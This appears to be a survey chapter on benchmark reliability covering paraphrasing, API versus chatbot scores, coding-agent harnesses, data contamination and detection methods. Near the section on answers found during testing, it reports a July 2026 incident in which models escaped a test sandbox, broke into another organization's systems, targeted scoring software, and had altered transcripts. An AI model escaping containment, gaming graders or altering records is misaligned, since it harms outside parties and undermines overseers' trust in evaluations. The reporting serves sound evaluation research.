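Paraphrasing lowered scores more often than it raised them, which would be unlikely if wording only added random noise. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training. Older benchmarks tended to show the drop in more models, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. The paraphrases may also have been worse questions. The researchers had told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?", and they left manual checks of the paraphrases for later work.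 The experiment shows that scores depend on wording, but not how much of the drop was due to the models rather than the quality of the paraphrases.

The ranking hardly changed when the benchmarks were reworded. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after rewording was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so, ignoring ties, more than 95 percent of model pairs stayed in the same order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24 percent, about what guessing would give, to 87 percent. Rewording is less likely to change the order of models that far apart, so the result is weak evidence that two models one percentage point apart would stay in order.

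*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes testing several wordings of each question and reporting the share of questions a model gets right on every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right on at least one. For a single question that a model gets right in three of six wordings, these would be 0, 50 and 100 percent.

### Programming interfaces and chatbots

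Testers usually send questions to a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software submit thousands of prompts automatically, but most people use the company's chatbot. To find out whether API scores also hold for chatbots, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families between March and May 2026. They used items from nine benchmarks, ran each five times, opened a new chat for every question and turned off memory. The two versions of each prompt went out within seconds of each other, in case a company updated its model during the study.

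Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the programming interface than through the chatbots, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Test-retest agreement was also higher, at 96.9 percent against 94.8. The accuracy gap reached 19 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, but the chatbots did better on some other benchmarks.

The access route (programming interface or chatbot) also changed rankings, especially where scores were close. On MMLU, where every system scored about 92 to 96 percent, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). On a knowledge test with scores from 12 to 63 percent, they were nearly identical (0.96). On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5 points through the programming interface but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chatbot.

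Chatbots add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Adding published versions of these instructions to requests sent through the programming interface lowered agreement between runs to about the chatbots' level, but the gap in accuracy remained. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning did not reliably close it either. The companies do not reveal exactly which model version answers in a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from different models. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to people deciding whether to trust a chatbot, and it is a reason for researchers comparing models to test them all through chatbots or all through the programming interface.

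### The coding scores of September 2026

In one week at the start of September 2026, four companies released models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists scores of 75.4 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A reader might conclude that Meta had the best coding model.

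The benchmark is too small to support that conclusion. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 tasks, which the public leaderboard runs four times for each configuration. For a single run at 75.4 percent, the formula above gives an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. Averaging four runs reduces this uncertainty but can't remove the part that comes from having only 113 tasks. A paired comparison might separate the models, but only if all four models had been tested under the same conditions.

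A coding agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, controls how much of its earlier work it can still see, and sets time limits and retries. Marie argues that a score on a coding-agent benchmark should be attributed to the whole system, and that the launch tables mixed results from different systems. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard, whereas a company can tune the harness for its own model.

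Companies have published very different scores for the same model. On the AutomationBench benchmark, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its own Opus 5 and 19.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3 and 46.7 percent for the same two models. Both companies ranked Opus 5 higher, but their scores for each model differed by 23 to 27 points. Within each company's results, the two models were only about 4 to 7 points apart. Marie attributes such discrepancies between companies to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but the published information does not show which.

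Comparisons that name the harness suggest that changing it can move a model's score by several points. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, which tests understanding of existing code, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 with OpenAI's Codex harness and 36.3 with the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 with Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 with mini-SWE-agent. These gaps are modest, and the leaderboard ranks the two GPT-5.4 entries as tied. Marie cites a larger effect from earlier research, in which a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points.

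Meta's 75.4 percent also came from a "max" reasoning setting that customers could not yet use, as TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* noted. Meta said it would release the setting after more safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Anyone trying to repeat the score on launch day would have had to use a lower setting.

### What a report must disclose

For other testers to repeat a score, they need to know:

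- the exact model version, the access route and the dates of the test
- the temperature, the reasoning setting and any limits on tokens, time or cost
- the full prompt, including the system prompt, solved examples and order of the options
- the benchmark version, the items used and any groups they belong to
- the number of runs per item and how the tester combined them
- the software that extracted and scored the answers, and how it treated refusals, missing answers and crashes
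- for an agent, the harness and its version, the tools, and the rules for retries and timeouts

Readers need the standard error of the original score to judge whether a repeated score agrees with it. A comparison between models should include the paired difference, its confidence interval, and the source of any scores taken from other work. Publishing the result for every item lets readers make paired comparisons that the original tester did not think of.

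Even full disclosure can't guarantee a repeatable score, because companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. If the tester has saved the model's replies, others can at least check the scoring after the original model is gone.

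## Data contamination: how test items reach a model and what they do to its score

A model that saw the test questions in training can score too high, even if the tester discloses every setting and repeats the test many times. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the ability the test claims to measure. For example, a model may have read the published case reports used to build a medical test. That gives it a shortcut if the test is supposed to measure diagnostic reasoning, but if the test is supposed to measure medical knowledge, reading the reports is a legitimate way to acquire that knowledge.

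### Kinds of exposure

In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, so the answer is 3 bolts. A model could have an advantage on this problem for several reasons.

| What reached the model | Example | What a correct answer still shows |
|---|---|---|
| The item and its answer | A web page with the robe problem and its solution | Perhaps only that the model remembers the page |
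| The item without its answer | A forum post asking for help with the problem | The model can work out the answer, though the wording is familiar |
| A paraphrase or translation with the answer | The same problem in German, or about a coat and wool | The model can match a problem to a solution it knows |
| New problems of the same type | A thousand exercises about adding a quantity and its half | The model can solve this type of problem, but perhaps no other |
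| The answer, during the test | A web search that turns up the answer key | The model can search |

The boundaries between these kinds can shift. If a developer collects unanswered questions from forums and trains a model on a stronger model's replies, the developer adds the missing answers to the training data. Angulo and colleagues group paraphrases and translations with exact copies because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented all three. A developer could still write exercises of the same type without seeing the benchmark.

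### How test items get into training data

People copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so developers can't keep a test out of training just by excluding the original file. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add that a model can pick up test items from another model's output. They note that as early as 2020, GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90 percent of the items in some benchmarks as contaminated.

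Test items can enter training data by accident. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of the 450 items in a logic test shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. The researchers had drawn both from the same collection, the only source their software did not check, because they assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the leaked items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model, so subtracting the same amount from every score could not have corrected them all.

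Filtering doesn't always catch even exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5 percent of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error.

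### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 items have leaked. A model that can solve 60 percent of the items without having seen them gets 240 of the 400 clean items right. If it answers 95 percent of the leaked items correctly, its total is 335, or 67 percent. A model that can solve 65 percent and has seen none of the items gets 325 and ranks below it.

The general formula is:

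inflation = share of items leaked × (accuracy on leaked items − true ability)

In this example the gain is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60), or 7 percentage points. A model with a true ability of 90 percent would gain only 1 point from the same leak. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most and can make a group of models look more evenly matched than they are. If both models in the example had seen the same 100 items, they would score 67 and 71 percent and stay in the right order.

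A tester who knows which items leaked can score the model on the other 400 and recover the 60 percent, as long as the leaked items were no easier than the rest. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a harsher correction, giving no credit for leaked items. They tested four base models (models that have only been pre-trained) on 20 benchmarks. They let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and counted another test item as leaked if the model wrote it out in full, including its answer.

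Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K and 96 percent of HumanEval from memory, including a typo in one of the programming problems. Correcting for contamination lowered its average across the benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 percent and moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points.

Reciting a test at this length is very strong evidence that the model trained on it. The corrected scores are harder to interpret, because the rule counts recited items as wrong even if the model could have solved them anyway. It would give the 60 percent model in the example a score of 48. ERNIE recited 80.1 percent of the GSM8K items, so its corrected score could be at most 19.9 percent. Its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 percent, which means it solved about 86 percent of the problems it did not recite. Either it is good at grade-school math, or it had seen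 those problems too and did not reproduce them exactly. The corrected scores therefore do not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

### Planting test items on purpose

Exposure to test items doesn't always inflate a model's score. To find out when it does, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) inserted questions and answers from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, into web text and trained small models on it from scratch. Some questions appeared 4 times, others 12, 32 or 144 times, and 10,000 questions never appeared. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

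| Parameters | Never seen | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 81 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 93 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 92 | 95 |

Repeating test questions four times in the training data raised the smallest model's accuracy on them by 6 points and the largest model's by 16, because larger models memorize more readily. With 144 repetitions, the smallest model scored far higher on the repeated questions than the largest model did on questions it had not seen.

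These models had about 20 training tokens for each parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. Developers now usually train for much longer, and longer training can erase the effect. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in one model's training and then continued with new text. After a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the model did no better on the planted questions, even those repeated 144 times, than on unseen ones. In a similar experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect also faded but remained statistically significant for questions repeated 144 times.

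The model needed new text to forget the test questions completely. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model stopped forgetting before the effect of contamination had disappeared. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions concentrated at the beginning or end.

They saw the same fading in OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Inserting four benchmarks into its training data four times each raised its scores on them by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

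Part of the explanation is weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the weight decay, the share of an old update that survives T further steps at a constant learning rate is:

surviving share = (1 − γλ)^T

If γλ is 0.0001, 37 percent remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000. Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data and that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10 percent of its own. The estimate for Llama is indirect, because they had to assume its weight decay and could not add test questions to its training data.

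Other experiments can seem to contradict these results. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that a single copy of the MATH test set in the training data was enough to push small models past the limit usually projected for any amount of clean training. *The Contamination Paradox* offers the explanation that how much a model memorizes depends on its number of parameters and on the benchmark's share of its training text. One copy makes up a much larger share of a small training run than of a run with trillions of tokens. Consistent with this, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters was more sensitive to a few copies when it trained on 100 billion tokens than when it trained on 500 billion.

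A few copies of a test early in a long pre-training run are therefore unlikely to matter much. Copies that appear late in training, or keep appearing, are more worrying. ERNIE's recitations show that a recent model can retain whole benchmarks. These experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, so they are less reassuring about the largest models.

### Paraphrases and translations

Developers usually look for leaked items by searching for matching text, which misses items that have been thoroughly reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues searched instead for "semantic duplicates," training examples so similar in logic to a test item that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Their search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pre-training data, and they used a language model to judge the likely matches. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of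 short Python exercises, and of 76 percent of the problems in a benchmark from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

These figures need careful interpretation because the definition is broad. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and almost any large collection of code contains functions that do this. Solving the exercise after training on such code is not necessarily cheating, just as it would not be for a programmer who had written such a function before.

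To measure the effect of such duplicates, the researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on those items, and by just as much on the other half, which this training did not include in any form. It did not improve on TrueDetective, a related test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improved on the benchmark but not on similar tasks. The evidence that nothing carried over is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective before the training, close to the 24 percent expected from guessing. The test may have been too hard to reveal an improvement.

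In a more realistic version, rewordings made up 5 percent of 10,000 training examples, four for each practiced item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpracticed half of MuSR than copies trained without the rewordings. But the researchers estimated the rate of four per item from MBPP and found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

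Other benchmarks gave different results. Rewordings did not help with ZebraLogic. Rewordings of MBPP raised scores on unpracticed MBPP items by 7 points and the HumanEval score from 55 to 67 percent, which suggests that the model had learned some programming.

### Soofi S and GPQA Diamond

On July 13, 2026, a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Its training data included reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, meant to familiarize the model with test formats. By July 24, people examining the published data had found reworded GPQA test items among them, including items from GPQA Diamond, in English and in machine-translated German.

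The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports the consortium's explanation of how GPQA test items got into its data. GPQA has no practice questions, and the data-sharing site Hugging Face stores all of GPQA's test items under the default label "train." The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test.

Soofi S's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent during training, or about 22 more correct answers out of 198. This did not alert the developers because other scores were also rising, including HumanEval, which went up by 18 points. Without a copy of the model trained on the same data minus the leaked items, nobody can say how many of the 22 answers came from the leak. At launch, Soofi S led an Nvidia model of the same design by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but because of the leak, that lead is no longer good evidence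 that Soofi S has more scientific knowledge.

The consortium dropped GPQA and recalculated the overall results for all the models in its comparison, and their ranking did not change. One of its members, the company Ellamind, also tested Soofi S on questions it had kept private and confirmed the results. A test by an outsider would have been more convincing, but outsiders could discover the error only because the consortium had published its training data.

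### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of its items. They might add question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training data, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this practice in 56 base models. They fitted the following equation to the models' accuracy:

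accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

In this equation, C is the amount of computation used in pre-training and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is the rate at which they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such preparation in their reports, and 0 for older ones. θ is the lead of the newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

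The researchers then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

They also reproduced the lead artificially by giving some of the older models practice. These models gained a similar advantage over the rest, which disappeared after both groups received further practice.

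Memorized test items probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, newer models had a special advantage when questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, but not when testers used the same questions and compared the probabilities of the full answers. If the newer models had remembered the answers, the format should have mattered less.

Giving every model equal practice takes computing time, and suitable exercises don't exist for every task. It also can't show that the newer models' original scores were false, because those models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, and perhaps at solving math problems too.

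### Cheating, teaching or learning

A developer who knowingly trains a model on test items is cheating. The Soofi S developers trained on test items by accident, but an accidental leak can distort a score just as much. Preparing a model for a type of test is harder to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it malpractice, and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. A developer who wants a model to answer questions has a good reason to train it on questions.

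Teachers face a similar problem, because students who practice spotting the likeliest option on a multiple-choice test mostly learn to take such tests, rather than a skill such as long division. Changing the task shows whether they have learned the skill. Angulo and colleagues note that models with high scores on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

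Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on coding agents using MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 percent on the original tasks to 68.0 on the modified ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks were harder. Both models still solved more than 60 percent of them, so most of their skill carried over.

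Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has practiced for a test or seen it. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, checks their work with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on only one. In another run, they asked the model to list its instructions for a task to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. It gave the ranges that the hidden test required for all four voices, though the task did not mention any. Voice ranges are in music textbooks, so that answer might have been an educated guess. The increase from one task to nine is harder to explain without some exposure to the tests.

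Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that contamination doesn't matter if developers can train on every common task. That may be true for a company that wants help with common tasks. But a score obtained this way supports a claim about familiar types of problems, and anyone who reads it as a measure of general reasoning needs evidence from unfamiliar ones.

### Answers found during the test

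A model with tools can find the answers during the test, even if its training data did not contain them. In a coding test, the project's version history may contain the fix, a problem that has affected SWE-bench. A model with web access may find the benchmark and its answers online.

A model may also break out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organization's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they had been targeting the scoring software. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such escapes would happen otherwise.

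Benchmark developers can't rule out this kind of contamination in advance, because it depends on what a model does during each run. The same model might solve a problem when web access is off and look up the solution when it is on. Testers can usually tell which happened from the record of the model's searches and the files it opened, but in the July incident investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

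## Detecting contamination and building tests that resist it

Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. Detection methods differ in the access they require and the contamination they miss.

### Searching the training data

Anyone with a copy of the training data can search it for test items. The usual method is to split each item into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, such as 13 words, and flag the item if any of them appears in the training data. The study of Olmo 3 showed that such searches detect reworded items poorly.

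Searches for test text in training data also produce false positives. The reading test SQuAD, for example, takes its passages from Wikipedia. A search can therefore flag SQuAD for a model that was trained on Wikipedia but not on the questions, as Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

### Token probabilities

A tester who doesn't have the training data can check how well the model predicts the text of an item. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the tokens in its training text, so a model trained on an item should give few of the item's tokens a very low probability.

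One such method is Min-K% Prob. The tester runs the item through the model, records the probability of each token, keeps the lowest K percent and averages their logarithms. The method ignores the other tokens because most models can predict common words whether or not they were trained on the text.

Suppose an item has ten tokens and K is 20, so the tester keeps two. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, and the item's score is their average, −5.8. A model that had memorized the item might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of −1.2.

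It is hard to decide which scores are suspicious, because a problem in simple, conventional language can score high even if the model was not trained on it. To set a cutoff, the tester needs similar items that were certainly not in the training data, such as ones written after the model's release. The tester also needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

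### The order of the items

Oren and colleagues devised a contamination test that uses the order of the items in the published file and has a known rate of false alarms. If that order is random, a model that was not trained on the file should give it no higher probability than any other order. A model that was trained on the file may have memorized the order and so give it a higher probability.

The tester joins the items in their published order into one long text and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. The tester then shuffles the items many times and calculates the same total for each shuffled order. The p-value is:

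p = (number of shuffled orders scoring above the published order + 1)/(number of shuffles + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffled orders score higher, p is 3/100, or 0.03. For a model that never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top three only 3 percent of the time. If 40 shuffled orders score higher, p is 0.41 and the tester has no evidence of a leak.

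With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. A second version of the test avoids this limit by splitting the file into, say, 50 parts. For each part, the tester subtracts the average score of the shuffled orders from the score of the published order. The tester then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero.

To try out the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The second version of the method missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For sets that appeared ten or more times, p-values were below one in ten billion. In further trials, the threshold for reliable detection was about four copies.

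They then tested five open models on public benchmarks and found little evidence of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, which they considered borderline because they had made so many comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several models with about 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, at the 0.001 level.

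Such results are convincing only if the published order was random. XQUAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, a model may give that order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected a similar problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. As a check on their other results, they ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers, and the test flagged nothing.

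The test also needs token probabilities, and it detects a leak only if the training data contained the items verbatim and in their published order.

### Finishing a half-shown item

A simpler test works with any model that will continue a text. The tester shows the model the first part of an item and checks whether it writes the rest word for word.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this test to investigate other researchers' finding that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

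One MATH-500 problem begins, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question (about whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power) and the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question. The table shows the percentage of problems that two models completed exactly when given the first 60 percent of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
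|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems without seeing how they ended. On LiveMathBench, it did so for only 2 percent.

The newer tests are an essential control because some endings are easy to guess. With 80 percent of each problem visible, the Qwen model completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. But guessing cannot explain a fall from 54.6 percent to zero, so the fall is very strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500. If a model fails to recite an item, that is weaker evidence that it has not seen the item, because a model can benefit from an item that it cannot reproduce exactly. OpenAI later used a related recall probe on SWE-bench Verified.

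Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, which could not have leaked, and repeated the reinforcement learning on some of them. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that on MATH-500, random rewards had helped the Qwen model retrieve memorized answers. This explanation is less certain than the contamination, because the arithmetic problems are not only newer than MATH-500 but also different in kind. New competition problems would have been a closer comparison.

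### Newly written twins

Testers can measure how much a model's score depends on familiar items by also testing it on new items that resemble them as closely as possible. This method does not require access to the training data or token probabilities.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write new ones with the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, since models struggle with large numbers. Of the 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained and became GSM1k.

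Several checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

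Among the newer models, the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. (Al-Lawati and colleagues cite the same study for a drop of up to 13 percent.) The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

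A gap between scores on old and new items does not prove that the old ones leaked. Models with larger gaps tended to give the GSM8K text a higher probability, as expected if they had memorized some of it, but there were clear exceptions, including a model with a large gap that gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers' reward system may have passed on information about the solutions. Developers might also have trained on similar problems, or kept the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

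The absence of a gap also does not prove that the items did not leak. A model that can already solve nearly all grade-school problems has little to gain from seeing them. Zhang and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation for the leading models' results. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop, and it would be odd if the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data.

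### When a detector finds nothing

The studies of GSM8K show that a detector can miss inflated scores. The order test gave Mistral-7B a p-value of 0.51 on GSM8K, which is no evidence of a leak. Yet nearly every Mistral model did worse on the newly written matching problems. The models may have seen the GSM8K problems in another form, or too few times for the order test to detect, or they may have trained on very similar problems.

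Reinforcement learning makes detection harder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with solutions from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish the leaked questions from the unseen ones. They measured success as the chance that a random leaked question gets a more suspicious score than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

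At first, Min-K% Prob and similar methods reached about 73 percent. The more reinforcement learning the model received, the weaker the signal became, but the model still benefited from the leak. After reinforcement learning on clean problems, the contaminated model averaged 45.6 percent on the six benchmarks, while a model that had never seen the test items averaged 40.5 percent.

When Wang and colleagues instead contaminated finished reasoning models, nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The training had also made the models more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so the seen and unseen halves looked alike.

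Test items can also leak during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that existing detectors performed close to chance in this case too, and that their new method, Self-Critique, did considerably better. Such leaks may matter less, at least in small amounts. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a short period of reinforcement learning on the test questions raised scores no more than the same training on other questions.

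A negative result from a weak detector is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Suppose 100 of 200 models are contaminated, and a detector flags 20 of those and, wrongly, 5 of the clean ones. Of the 175 unflagged models, 80 are contaminated, or 46 percent, compared with 50 percent before the test. A flag is far more informative, because 20 of the 25 flagged models, or 80 percent, are contaminated.

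### Marker strings, encryption and private tests

Benchmark makers can also try to keep test items out of training data. The easiest way is to put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the benchmark. Model developers can then discard any document that contains the string. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on a document that contains it, though that document may not have included any test items. The method fails if developers don't filter their data or if someone copies the questions without the string.

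Benchmark makers can also publish the items encrypted and provide the key separately. Web crawlers then collect only unreadable text, while researchers can still decrypt the file. But the protection is lost if anyone posts a readable copy.

A private test gives stronger protection because its makers run it themselves and never publish the items, but outsiders cannot inspect it. Anyone can find GSM8K's wrong answer to the soda problem because the problems are public. If a private test had the same error, outsiders would have to rely on its makers to notice.

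Private items do not stay entirely private either, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that companies would train on GSM1k questions, but they held back some extra problems in case the questions leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95 percent. Such a promise keeps the items secret while the test is most useful and lets outsiders check them later.

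### Dated and refreshed questions

If every item has a date, testers can restrict a model's score to items that appeared after its training data ended. Refreshed benchmarks regularly add new items to keep this possible. LiveBench, for example, uses recent sources and questions with objectively correct answers, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare this year's model with last year's. Small test sets also make scores less precise. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so the standard error for a model that solves half of them is 9 percentage points. A model could score 10 points lower on the newer exam because of contamination of the older one, harder problems or chance.

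Writing good questions is also expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, put the cost of GPQA's 448 questions at more than $120,000. And new questions are safe from contamination only until developers next collect training data.

### Whether private tests stay useful longer

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks with the following index:

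saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score)/standard error of the difference

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, and near 0 when the scores are far apart. On MATH-500, where the top five scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five were 11.4 points apart, the index was 0.22.

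Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and warned benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also used one set of leaderboard results for each benchmark and did not track how fast the scores converged.

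Even strong evidence that private tests saturate as fast as public ones would not show that private tests leak as much. Five models can all score 98 percent on a test because they saw the answers or because they can solve the problems. Keeping a test private protects against leaks, but it cannot keep the test difficult as models improve.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so MATH-500 counted as a test with about 22 items. With all 500, its index would be about 0.14 instead of 0.92. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, the ranking changed little, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five.

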